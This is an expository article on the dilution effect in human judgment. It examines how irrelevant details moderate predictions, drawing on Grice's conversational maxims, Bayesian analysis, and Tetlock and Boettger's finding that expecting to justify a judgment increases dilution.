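# Why irrelevant details sway judgments: conversational norms and accountability

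## The dilution effect and the rules of conversation

The dilution effect is a finding from the psychology of judgment that people tend to make less extreme judgments when they receive a useful fact along with several useless ones than when they receive the useful fact alone. In the standard demonstration, one group learns that a university student studies 31 hours a week and guesses his grade point average (an American measure of marks, usually out of 4.0). Another group learns that he studies only 3 hours and guesses a much lower average. Further groups learn the same number of hours plus some facts with no bearing on grades, such as how many plants he keeps, and their guesses for the two students are closer together.

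Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) first fully demonstrated the effect, and Zukier (1982) confirmed it. According to the summary of both sets of studies in Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people drew strong conclusions from the study hours alone, then moderated them, sometimes dramatically, when irrelevant details were added. In this literature, information is diagnostic if, taken alone, it helps predict the thing in question, as study hours help predict grades, and nondiagnostic if it does not. A regressive judgment is one that lies closer to the average, or to the middle of the scale, than it otherwise would.

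Tetlock and Boettger ran the grade task again with undergraduates, this time naming the student Robert. They told participants that the average at his university was 3.0 and that they should predict exactly that if they found nothing useful in his description. Among participants whose answers were confidential, 20 knew only how many hours Robert studied, and their predictions differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.575 grade points. Another 20 also read other facts about him, such as that his friends thought him honest, he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, he called himself cheerful, and he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Their predictions differed from 3.0 by an average of only 0.315. Predictions for a hard-working Robert fell from about 3.6 to 3.3, and those for an idle Robert rose from about 2.4 to 2.7.

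The useless facts therefore reduced the distance from the average by about 45%. In another version of the description, the 31-hour Robert found most of his courses boring, or the 3-hour Robert found most of his extremely interesting. These facts are real evidence against the obvious prediction, and they reduced the distance to 0.175. The details about tennis and cheerfulness had about two-thirds as much effect. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the "weakening" is a difference between the averages of separate groups rather than a change in any one person's prediction.

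### How researchers check that a fact is useless

All of this depends on readers seeing the extra facts as useless, which an experimenter cannot simply assume. Tetlock and Boettger followed the pretest used by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, giving 45 undergraduates a list of 50 facts about a student. The undergraduates marked each fact with a plus if, by itself, it suggested a very high average, a minus if it suggested a very low one, and a zero if it was of no value either way. A fact qualified as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the undergraduates gave it a zero.

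Facts that are uninformative individually might still be informative together. Readers might see a cheerful, sporty, unattached man as a type, and associate that type with poor grades. Zukier had already worried about this, and Tetlock and Boettger copied his solution. They showed the whole set of nondiagnostic facts to 15 people and asked whether such a student would do better or worse than average. The answers indicated that the facts were as uninformative together as they were individually.

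The details might also make Robert sound ordinary. If playing a bit of tennis suggests an average student, then readers who move their predictions toward 3.0 are making a reasonable inference. To rule this out, Tetlock and Boettger asked 40 more people to rate the facts with an extra option, "indicative of an average grade". More than 80% still called each of the chosen facts uninformative. The raters were willing to use the new option, since more than half of them picked it for 15 of the 50 facts they rated across the grade task and a companion task.

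The checks are good, but they leave some room for doubt. A fact could pass if only 80% of raters saw no significance in it. If four facts each barely passed, and the dissenters were scattered at random, about six readers in ten would see some significance in at least one of the four. To produce dilution, those readers would have to take the facts as pointing systematically the opposite way from the study hours, and the test of the combined set showed no sign of this. A pretest of this kind also can't reproduce the setting of the experiment. The raters judged whether each item on a list was of any use, while the participants read a description of a person and made a prediction. A fact that seems useless on a list may seem more relevant in a description that somebody has written for the reader's benefit.

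### Dilution from both sides

In Tetlock and Boettger's data, irrelevant details raised the predicted grades of the idle student about as much as they lowered those of the hard-working one. Across all versions of the description, the average distance from 3.0 was 0.41 on one side and 0.42 on the other. Readers' liking for Robert's honesty and cheerfulness therefore doesn't explain the effect, because it would have raised both predictions.

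The same effect appeared in a companion task on a much darker subject. Participants estimated how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient, David, was a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the average. Some read that violent sadomasochistic fantasies aroused him and that he had a serious drinking problem. Others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school. With only those facts, people who answered confidentially placed him 2.35 points from the middle. When they also learned details such as that he had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes, the distance fell to 1.45, because both the suspicious and the reassuring descriptions led to less extreme estimates.

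Irrelevant details weaken stereotypes in the same way. *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members* (Fein and Hilton, 1992) describes another of the 1981 experiments, in which people estimated how strong an electric shock a student could stand. When they knew only the student's major, they expected an engineering student to tolerate more than a music student. Irrelevant personal facts, such as the student being Catholic, narrowed the gap. Most readers will welcome this dilution because it weakened a prejudice about music students.

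Dilution also occurs in moral judgments. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged the character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details made judgments of both groups less extreme, although the result was more robust for those who had behaved badly. If that asymmetry is real, irrelevant detail softens condemnation somewhat more than it tempers praise. Other researchers have found dilution in product evaluations and probability estimates, but Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, could not reproduce it in the grade task with 796 people.

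### Is it a mistake?

A regressive judgment is not wrong just because it is regressive. If study hours predict grades only loosely, a guess of 3.3 for the 31-hour student may well be nearer the truth than a guess of 3.6. What looks wrong is the reason for the change. Tetlock and Boettger make the point by comparison with multiple regression, the statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others. Suppose a statistician predicts a grade $G$ from study hours $H$ and number of plants $P$:

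$$G = a + bH + cP$$

If the number of plants is unrelated both to grades and to study hours, the best value of $c$ is zero, and $b$ is the same as it would be without the plant count. The prediction for a student who studies 31 hours therefore does not change. By this standard, a person may give study hours a lot of weight or very little, but learning the number of plants should not change that weight.

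Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley attributed the error to resemblance, arguing that a student with plants and a tennis racket looks less like the typical idler or the typical star. Another interpretation makes the participants look more sensible. In the experiments, someone chose the facts and gave them to participants along with a question, whereas the regression standard treats the facts as measurements that nobody selected. People have firm expectations about what information others will give them along with a question, and the best-known account of those expectations comes from philosophy.

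### What hearers expect of speakers

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, begins from the observation that talk is not normally a string of disconnected remarks. The people in a conversation share some purpose, even if only a vague one, and each expects the others to say what that purpose calls for at the moment they speak. Grice named this expectation the cooperative principle. Under it he grouped more specific rules, or maxims, in four categories, and he gave each a parallel from practical life in which nobody need speak at all:

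- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A man mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to pass him four, not two or six.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack evidence for. A cook who asks for sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. A cook who is mixing a cake does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, which might be welcome later.
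- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity. A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

These maxims are premises more than rules of etiquette. Because hearers assume that speakers follow them, hearers can work out things that nobody has said. In Grice's example for the maxim of relation, a man standing beside a car that plainly will not move tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer literally states only where the garage is, but it would be pointless if the garage were shut or had no petrol to sell. Since the driver assumes that the answer is relevant, he concludes that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage may well be open and have petrol.

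Grice called a conclusion of this kind a conversational implicature, and he held that it must always be possible to spell out the reasoning behind it, even when the hearer grasps it at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*, people process implicatures all the time and are mostly unaware of doing so. A participant in an experiment could therefore act on an assumption of relevance without being able to report it. Implicatures can also be cancelled. The driver drops the inference if the passer-by adds that the garage closed last year, or if it becomes clear that the passer-by is not trying to help. Psychologists can therefore test whether an effect depends on an assumption of relevance, because such an effect should shrink when people lose their grounds for the assumption.

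Grice admitted that "be relevant" leaves open questions he found exceedingly difficult, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. He was also unsure why hearers are entitled to count on cooperation. One answer, which he called dull but adequate at a certain level, is that people learn the habit in childhood and keep it. He hoped to show that the habit is also rational, but said he could not do so until he understood relevance better. The difference matters for the dilution effect. If it is rational to expect relevance, people who look for a use for Robert's tennis are doing something reasonable in an unusual situation, whereas if the expectation is only a habit, they are failing to notice that the situation is unusual.

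Grice, thinking of talkative speakers, remarked that surplus information may mislead hearers because they may suppose they were given it for a particular reason. A description of a student that mentions his study hours, honesty, tennis and love life has the same surplus, and a reader who wonders why the tennis is included can easily conclude that the experimenter thinks it matters.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, argue that the effect comes partly from the rules of everyday communication, which usually lead people to treat whatever a speaker presents as relevant. On this conversational explanation, people weaken their judgments because they assume the information they were given bears on the task. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, describe a field divided between those who accept a conversational explanation and those who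 trace the effect to how people think about evidence or about one another.

A further claim is that accountability, the expectation of having to explain or justify one's judgment to someone, increases dilution. Tetlock and Boettger found that participants who expected an interview about their judgments diluted them more, even though one might expect accountability to make people more careful and so less easily swayed by trivia. This claim is compatible with the conversational one, since a person who must defend a judgment to the people who supplied the facts has good reason to find a use for each of them. But either effect could occur without the other. The extra effort prompted by accountability might increase dilution in someone who has no opinion about why the details are there, and an assumption of relevance might weaken a judgment that nobody will ask about.

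## How assuming relevance can turn a useless detail into evidence

Take a participant who has just read that Robert studies 31 hours a week, is honest and cheerful and plays a little tennis, and who must now predict his grades. On the conversational explanation, the tennis changes the prediction in four steps:

1. The experimenter presents the tennis along with a question about grades.
2. The participant assumes that someone included the tennis because it bears on grades. This belief is the relevance assumption.
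3. The participant looks for the connection. Sport might take time away from books, or it might be a sign of energy.
4. The participant settles on a connection and adjusts the prediction to fit it.

Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to write down their thoughts before predicting, and some of those who expected an interview made connections like these. One thought Robert's short romances were a sign of emotional instability, and another thought his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. Both expected this to hurt his grades. A third thought that someone who plays sport now and then has plenty of energy, which would help. These notes are good evidence that people look for connections, but they don't show why. The participants may have trusted the experimenter's choice of facts, or they may have been making a story out of whatever was in front of them. The best-known evidence on that question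 comes from a different problem, about lawyers and engineers.

### The lawyer and engineer problem

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short sketch of each. Another 86 people read the same story with the numbers reversed. Everyone then saw the same five sketches, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was 45, conservative, careful and ambitious. He took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

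The share of engineers in the whole group, known as the base rate, should greatly affect the answers. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds that a man is an engineer equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor measuring how much better his sketch fits engineers than lawyers. That factor is the same for both sets of participants, so the odds in one set should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the odds in the other. If a sketch leads people told of 30 engineers to answer 50%, it should lead people told of 70 engineers to answer about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

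One of the sketches comes closer to dilution. Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, a description Kahneman and Tversky wrote to carry no information about his profession. The median estimate of the chance that he was an engineer was 50%, whether the group had 30 engineers or 70. When the same participants judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% and 70%, so the uninformative sketch had led them to ignore the proportions. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by resemblance, and Dick resembles an engineer and a lawyer equally.

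In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) considered how someone would interpret these instructions as part of a conversation. Psychologists had produced the sketches using interviews and tests, the respected tools of their profession. A panel of experts, whom participants would probably assume were also psychologists, had done the task very accurately, and participants would earn a bonus for coming close to the experts' answers. The sketch changed from question to question while the base rate stayed the same, so without the sketches every question would have had the same answer. A cooperative listener would conclude that the experimenter wanted people to use the sketches.

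To test this, Schwarz and colleagues gave 44 German students a sketch of Hans K., a close copy of Jack, and told them all that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Some students read that a person had written the sketch. Others read that a computer had drawn the sentences at random from a file about him, which removes the usual reason for thinking that each sentence is there for a purpose. The researchers also varied how they framed the task. In the psychology version, psychologists had compiled the information and were the experts who did well, and in the statistics version unspecified researchers had compiled it and statisticians did well. Each combination had 11 students, who gave these average probabilities that Hans was an engineer:

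| Framing of the task | A person wrote the sketch | A computer drew the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology version, which follows the original instructions, the answer fell from 76% to 40%, most of the way back to the base rate of 30%, when a computer replaced the human author. The students read the same sketch in both cases, so a good part of its influence seems to have come from the belief that somebody had chosen what to put in it.

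In the statistics version, the difference went the other way, though it was not statistically reliable. Schwarz and colleagues had said beforehand that they had no clear prediction for this version, and they suggest that a random sample sounds trustworthy to people who are thinking statistically. They may be right, but a theory that can accommodate a result in either direction gains little support from it. The computer's sentences also came on a printout, numbered and on separate lines, so they read less like a portrait of a man. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, ask whether people's use of base rates depends on how they represent the problem to themselves, and regard random sampling as crucial to that representation. Mentioning a random draw might therefore have reminded students of base rates without making them think about anyone's intentions, but this doesn't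 explain why it failed to have the same effect in the statistics version.

Schwarz and colleagues ran a further experiment with 48 students in Illinois. Students who judged two different men from the same group gave an average of 73% for the man of interest. Those who judged only him gave 62%, and those who judged him twice, with a different base rate each time, gave 51%. The students seem to have taken whatever the experimenter varied as a hint about what he wanted them to use.

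People can also take the order of the facts as a hint. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, reviews seven studies by Krosnick, Li and Lehman (1990), who found that people relied more on the base rate when it came after the personal information than when it came before. Krosnick and his co-authors proposed that people think the first piece of information is enough to answer the question, so they assume a speaker who adds more must consider the addition important. The order mattered much less when participants learned that it was random.

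These studies make a reasonable case that people give weight to information partly because someone chose to present it. They do not show why the extra weight would make a judgment weaker. Hans's carpentry and puzzles fit the popular image of an engineer, so students who trusted the sketch had a reason to raise their estimate that he was one, and they raised it from a base rate of 30% to 76%. Robert's tennis gives no obvious reason to shift a judgment either way.

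### Why relevance alone does not weaken a judgment

Suppose a reader is 90% sure, on the strength of the study hours, that Robert's grades are above average. That is the same as odds of 9 to 1. The reader then learns about the tennis and assumes that it matters. Suppose that a favourable reading of the tennis (he has energy) would triple the odds, and an unfavourable reading (he is distracted) would cut them to a third:

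$$9 \times 3 = 27 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or } 96.4\% \qquad\qquad 9 \div 3 = 3 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or } 75\%$$

Assuming that the tennis is relevant doesn't settle whether it should raise or lower a participant's belief. If everyone starts at 90%, and half of the participants multiply their odds by three while the other half divide theirs by three, the average belief falls to 85.7%. An experimenter who saw only the averages would report dilution, although half of the participants had become more confident. The average falls only because it is taken in percentages, where a belief of 90% has far more room to fall than to rise. In terms of odds, the two changes cancel out.

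Readers who reasoned consistently by Bayes' rule would not split evenly, though. Anyone who is 90% sure that Robert is a good student should expect most relevant facts about him to be the kind that are true of good students. For the numbers above to hold, the relevant fact has to turn out favourable for three-quarters of good students and for one-quarter of the others. The reader should therefore expect a favourable fact with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is 70%, and the expected belief is

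$$0.70 \times 96.4\% + 0.30 \times 75\% = 90\%$$

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. A consistent person cannot expect new evidence to leave them less confident on average, because if they expected that, they should already be less confident. So even if every participant correctly assumed that the tennis was relevant, their predictions should not move toward the average. The conversational explanation also needs a reason why people take the tennis to point the opposite way from the study hours more often than they should.

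People may be so unsure what the tennis means that they guess, regardless of their existing opinion of Robert, and split evenly between readings. Such a split would lower average beliefs near the top of a percentage scale, as in the example, but would have much less effect on average grade predictions. A prediction of 3.6 can move up or down by 0.3 within the scale, so if half the participants moved each way by that amount, the average would not change. For the average to fall to 3.3 while half the participants stayed at 3.6, the other half would have to drop to 3.0, the university's average.

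Unfavourable readings may also come to mind more easily. Two of the three interpretations that Tetlock and Boettger quote count against good grades, and it seems easier to imagine how a hobby interferes with study than how it helps. But if tennis suggests distraction, it should further lower the predictions for Robert when he studies only 3 hours a week, and those predictions rose. To explain both results, we would have to assume that people find whichever reading runs against the study hours, so that tennis suggests distraction in a hard worker and energy in an idler.

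Grice's maxims may explain that. Listeners expect speakers to avoid redundancy, so they may look for a message in the detail beyond the one they took from the study hours. This is only a conjecture, and the quoted thoughts do not settle it, because Tetlock and Boettger do not specify which Robert each of the three participants had read about.

### When weak support counts against a claim

Weak evidence for a claim can also lower belief in it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, who offers some circumstantial evidence, jurors may become less convinced of the defendant's guilt than they were before, because they assume a prosecutor with anything better would have used it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) argue that the effect should appear only when listeners expect the speaker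 to present the strongest evidence available.

They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one to the judge. One contestant is rewarded if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter".

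Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is mild support for "longer", because the other four sticks would average 5 inches if all lengths were equally common, and the average of all five would be 5.2. But if this contestant always reveals the longest stick, the other four must all be shorter than 6 inches. They then average about 3.5 inches and the average of all five is (6 + 4 × 3.5) ÷ 5, or 4 inches, so the 6-inch stick is good evidence that the sticks are short, even though it is longer than the midpoint.

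Barnett and colleagues first showed 723 people an example set of sticks and asked which one each contestant would reveal. The participants then judged a new set, seeing one stick from each contestant in turn and giving a judgment after each on a scale where 50 was neutral. When the first stick was weak evidence, participants who had expected contestants to reveal their strongest stick gave that contestant's side an average of 34.7. Those who had not expected this gave an average of 50.1, so the weak stick made no difference to them. Across the whole sample, 67% had expected the strongest evidence.

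The conversational account predicts this pattern. A rival account, in which people count any evidence below some minimum strength as negative, can also explain why weak evidence backfires, but it does not explain why the effect would depend on what people expect of the speaker. The link is still a correlation, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign the expectations. They acknowledge that the people who expected weaker sticks may have differed from the others in attention or motivation.

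The inference can be correct even when no speaker is arguing a case. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, proved this for a fully rational observer of science, provided that researchers publish only their successes. They imagine a village beside a forest said to hold legendary animals, with a museum that displays every photograph the villagers have managed to take. An animal with many blurry photographs and no clear one is less likely to exist than an animal with no photographs at all. The blurry photographs show that many people have been looking, and one of them should have got a clear picture if the animal were real.

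In their mathematical version, greater interest in a claim leads to more studies of it, both weak and strong, and the observer does not know how much interest there was. Suppose weak studies succeed 20% of the time for true claims and 5% of the time for false ones. Strong studies succeed 90% of the time for true claims and 1% of the time for false ones. If the observer is uncertain enough about the level of interest, each additional weak success makes the claim less likely.

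In Robert's case, people would infer that a describer who knew of a prize or a row of top marks would have mentioned it, and that one who talks about tennis has nothing more useful to report. They would likewise infer that a describer of the idle Robert would have mentioned a failed exam if there were one to report. This premise therefore has an advantage over the idea that unfavourable readings come more easily, because it explains why both predictions move toward the average without needing extra assumptions.

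This explanation also requires some assumptions. Participants who learned only the study hours heard nothing about prizes or failed exams either, so that silence cannot by itself explain why the two groups differed. Readers must take the mention of tennis as a sign that the describer had room for more facts but nothing better to add. They must also believe that the describer knew Robert well and was trying to help them predict his grades. Nobody in the experiment told them that, whereas the judges in the Stick Contest knew exactly what each contestant wanted.

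### When a speaker gives more reasons than she needs

Readers may also infer something from the amount of information. If 31 hours of study were enough to predict Robert's grades, a reader might wonder why the describer went on, and conclude that his grades are less predictable than they looked. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues formally model a similar suspicion in *The lady doth protest too much!*. In their model, a speaker defends something she did, and her reasons make the listener wonder why she thought it needed defending.

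The model starts from a listener who takes reasons at face value. He has some opinion of how good the action was, and each good reason improves that opinion. The speaker wants him to believe that the action was at least good enough, but giving reasons takes effort. She therefore weighs the effort against the gain:

$$\text{value of speaking} = \ln P(\text{listener thinks the action good enough}) - \text{effort}$$

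In Pulapura and colleagues' simulation, an action is "good enough" if its value is at least 3, and giving reasons takes 1.5 units of effort. If the listener's opinion of the action centres on 5, with a standard deviation of 2, he is already 84% sure that it was good enough. Making him certain would add only 0.17 to the logarithm of that probability, so giving reasons isn't worth the effort. If his opinion centres on −1, the speaker's reasons raise the probability from about 2% to 16%, which adds about 1.9 to the logarithm and is worth the effort. A sensible speaker therefore gives reasons mainly to people she expects to disagree.

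A more sophisticated listener who hears four reasons for something he would have accepted anyway can infer that the speaker expected him to disapprove, and perhaps that there are grounds for disapproval he had not thought of. He then weighs the reasons against a mixture of his original opinion and the lower one she seems to have attributed to him. If he gives the lower opinion enough weight, he can end up less favourable than if she had said nothing.

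Pulapura and colleagues tested the model on 60 native English speakers, who each read 16 text-message conversations. In each conversation, one character mentioned something she had done and gave either four reasons for it or none. Some actions were trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, and any reasons she gave for them were unprompted. Others were important, such as moving to a new flat, and her friend had indirectly asked for the reasons. Participants rated how favourably the speaker had expected her friend to view the action, and how favourably the friend would view it now.

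Giving four reasons for a trivial action roughly halved the odds of a higher rating on the question about what the speaker had expected, but it had no such effect for important actions. So people appear to interpret unnecessary justification as a sign that the speaker foresaw disagreement, although the design cannot separate the importance of the action from whether someone had asked about it.

Reasons improved the friend's final opinion when the action was important and left it about the same when the action was trivial. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that for trivial actions, the suspicion offset the strength of the reasons, but the results are also consistent with the reasons having little effect.

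The experiment is only indirectly relevant to dilution because all the reasons were supportive. The researchers deliberately made them strong so that the weak evidence effect would not interfere. The finding that applies to Robert's case is that people draw conclusions from a speaker's decision to keep talking. Researchers still need to test whether people would do this when the extra details are about tennis and cheerfulness, and whether their own judgments would then weaken.

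### Whether the mistake is the reader's

Tetlock and Boettger treat dilution as an error for most of their paper, but at the end they suggest that if people weaken their judgments because they trust the experimenter, they may be responding rationally to the social situation. People rarely say things that have nothing to do with the purpose of a conversation, so a good Bayesian who receives a set of facts from an experimenter should start with a high probability that they are relevant. If this explains dilution, the effect should have a limit. News of methane storms on Jupiter should not affect predictions of Robert's grades, because nobody could connect the two, and the reader would start to doubt that whoever mentioned the storms was rational.

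Schwarz argues more broadly that bias researchers who present irrelevant facts as though they mattered are breaking the rules of conversation, and that participants have no reason to suspect it. He and his colleagues borrow the psychologist David Funder's (1987) distinction between an error, which is a departure from some standard in a laboratory task, and a mistake, which is a wrong judgment about the real world. People who trust speakers to be relevant may make errors in the laboratory but few mistakes outside it, where most speakers do try to be relevant.

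Some of the evidence Schwarz reviews suggests that people are more discerning than laboratory results imply. In studies of how people infer a writer's opinions, most participants recognised that an essay written to order was uninformative about its author, but they still used it. Leading questions about a car accident distorted people's memories when a researcher asked them, but not when the questions supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer. Schwarz explicitly extends the argument to dilution, though he thinks conversational processes contribute to it only "to some extent" and that most robust biases have several causes.

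The example of the 90% belief shows that a reader may reasonably assume the tennis is relevant and still have no general reason to move toward the average. To show that dilution is rational, its defenders must therefore show that the further premise is rational too. Chikina and Pegden proved that it can be rational to infer that no stronger evidence exists, if the reader has good grounds to think the describer would have passed it on. Guessing what the tennis means without regard to what one already believes about Robert is not rational, and neither is adopting the first interpretation that comes to mind.

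Tetlock and Boettger told participants that the information might or might not be useful to them, so participants had less reason than usual to assume that every fact mattered. This also weakens the claim that the experimenter misled them. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports that dilution disappeared when researchers tried to remove the assumption of relevance entirely. But Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed the same data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found weak support at best for the conversational explanation.

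Another reply comes from tasks with a known correct answer. Tetlock and Boettger themselves point out that dilution looks like a clear error when people judge which container a sample of marbles or balls came from, because the laws of probability determine how strongly each draw supports each container. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, used the same approach in a detective story. Participants earned money for accurate beliefs about which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They knew how likely each type of clue was if either man was guilty, and the clues appeared at random according to those probabilities. Some clues named a suspect. Others described details of the investigation and were equally likely whoever was guilty, so they gave participants no reason to change their beliefs.

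Participants still revised their beliefs by an average of 14 percentage points after a useless clue, and they often went back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues had strongly favoured one suspect. The answers of 37% of participants fitted a rule of returning to 50% after useless clues. When those clues were replaced in the same story with a plain message that there was no new information, the average revision was 5 points and the answers of only 9% of participants fitted the rule.

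Going back to 50% is a mistake by the standards of this task, and it cost participants money. No speaker had picked out the clue as important, and participants had the figures they needed to see that it was worthless. The experiment still doesn't rule out a conversational cause, because a clue in a detective story normally matters, and the effect nearly vanished when the experimenters said openly that they had nothing to add. People could be carrying over a habit from ordinary conversation even though they had enough information to drop it. If so, the weakening would come from conversational habits and still be an error, as critics of the conversational explanation say.

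Assuming relevance can also do harm outside the laboratory, because speakers are not always helpful. Albertazzi and colleagues extended their results with simulations in which people who respond to useless clues this way hold less accurate beliefs and take longer to decide. They point out that someone who wanted to keep others from reaching a firm conclusion could exploit this by supplying true but irrelevant details.

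## Why having to justify a judgment increased dilution

Before 1989, most of the evidence suggested that accountability improves judgment. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, summarise three of Tetlock's earlier experiments. In one, people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and changed their minds more readily when later evidence contradicted those impressions. In another, people who expected to do so were less prone to overattribution, the tendency to treat an essay as its author's sincere opinion even when someone else chose the side it took. The third dealt with overconfidence.

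In that third experiment, reported in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same test-takers' answers to 16 more. Participants who knew from the start they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Participants who learned this only after reading the first answers did no better than those who made their predictions anonymously. The timing suggests that accountability affects how people take in evidence, as well as what they are willing to say about it afterwards.

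Tetlock and colleagues think the effect of having to justify a judgment depends on what people know about their audience. Someone who knows the audience's opinion tends to adopt it, because that takes the least effort, and someone already committed to a position mostly tries to defend it. But someone who is uncommitted and does not know the audience's opinion tries to anticipate objections from every side, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. The researchers tested these predictions on 325 people who gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected to defend their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to someone whose opinions they did not know, while the rest answered in confidence. The results supported all three predictions.

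Preemptive self-criticism should help when people would otherwise overlook something important. Tetlock and Boettger reasoned that it should hurt judgment when only one clue is useful and the rest are irrelevant, because people who try to take everything into account will give the irrelevant facts some of the weight that the useful clue should get.

### The experiment

Tetlock and Boettger recruited 160 undergraduates for the two tasks described earlier, predicting Robert's grades and estimating how likely it was that David, the psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Each participant received one of four sets of facts. The first had only useful facts, and the second added useless ones. The third instead added facts that pointed the opposite way from the useful ones, such as the hard-working Robert's boredom with his courses. The fourth added facts that pointed the same way, so the hard-working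 Robert also enjoyed intellectual activities, and the David with violent fantasies also had no friends and had been sexually assaulted by his stepfather.

The experimenter assured half the participants that their answers were confidential and that even the researchers would not know who wrote what. The other half learned, before seeing any facts, that researchers would interview them afterwards about the types of information people use to form impressions of others. They were also asked to sign a form allowing the researchers to tape the interview. After reading each description, everyone had five minutes to think and write down their thoughts, then made a prediction and rated their confidence in it.

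The table gives the average distance of the predictions from the middle, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and a rating of 6 out of 11 for David.

| Facts provided | Grades, confidential | Grades, interview expected | Child abuse, confidential | Child abuse, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Useful and useless | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
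| Useful and opposing | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Useful and supporting | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

In the grade task, useless facts reduced the predictions' distance from the middle by about 82% among people who expected an interview, compared with 45% among those who answered confidentially. In the child abuse task, the reductions were about 82% and 38%. When accountable participants knew only Robert's study hours, they predicted grade averages about 1.24 points apart for the hard worker and the idler. When they also read about his tennis and cheerfulness, the gap was about 0.22.

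Accountable participants distinguished less between useless facts, such as David's skiing injury and love of jokes, and real evidence against the obvious conclusion. Tetlock and Boettger had considered the opposite possibility, that accountability would lead people to disregard the useless facts and respond only to the real counterevidence. When people answered confidentially, useless facts moderated their grade predictions 65% as much as opposing facts did, and the figure for the child abuse task was 41%. When people expected an interview, these figures were 94% and 91%.

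### Whether people were just being cautious

Tetlock and Boettger rejected the explanation that people who expect to be questioned play safe by making predictions near the middle, which are hard to attack. People playing safe should give moderate answers whatever they have read, but participants who had only useful facts made slightly more extreme predictions if they expected an interview. The difference was larger when they also had supporting facts. In the child abuse task, the participants who expected to explain their judgments on tape gave estimates 3.65 points from the middle, out of a possible 5, compared with 2.65 for the confidential group.

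The confidence ratings are also evidence against the idea that accountability simply made participants more cautious. Accountable participants were slightly less confident than the others in both tasks, averaging 4.39 against 4.71 for grades and 4.42 against 4.71 for child abuse. In the grade task, this drop did not depend reliably on which facts they had read, so they were somewhat less confident even when their predictions were as extreme as other participants'.

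These results rule out a general reluctance to give extreme answers, but people may still be cautious in some cases. A participant who knows only that Robert studies 31 hours a week can predict high grades and point to his studying, and an interviewer has little else to ask about. A participant who has also read that Robert never dated anyone for longer than two months may worry about being asked why they ignored that detail. Participants can easily defend a moderate prediction by saying they considered everything, whether or not they believe the prediction.

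The experiment can't separate this kind of caution from a real change of opinion. Everyone in the accountable group knew about the interview before reading the facts, and Tetlock and Boettger did not also ask for a confidential prediction. It would have helped to include a group that learned of the interview only after reading the facts and writing down its thoughts, like the late-informed group in Tetlock and Kim's experiment. Its members would have had the same motive to give a defensible answer, but the interview could not have changed how they read the description.

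Some evidence suggests that accountable people hold back selectively. In *Judgeability Concerns*, Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) told 80 Belgian students that somebody had been made to write an essay against euthanasia or against the closing of British coal mines. The students did not see the essay and knew almost nothing about its author, but they had to rate the author's real attitude from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour). Those who answered anonymously averaged 4.55, as if the assigned essay revealed the author's opinion. Those who expected to justify their answers to a research director averaged 5.6, closer to the neutral 7. When students in later experiments could read the essay, accountability by itself no longer removed the bias.

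Corneille and colleagues conclude that people express a judgment to the extent that they feel entitled to. Their later experiments also qualify Tetlock's finding that accountability reduces overattribution. If they are right, Tetlock and Boettger's accountable participants may have felt entitled to a firm opinion when they knew only Robert's study hours, but less entitled after reading a longer description that was mostly irrelevant to his grades. This would be a kind of caution that depends on the evidence, so the comparison with the other sets of facts does not rule it out.

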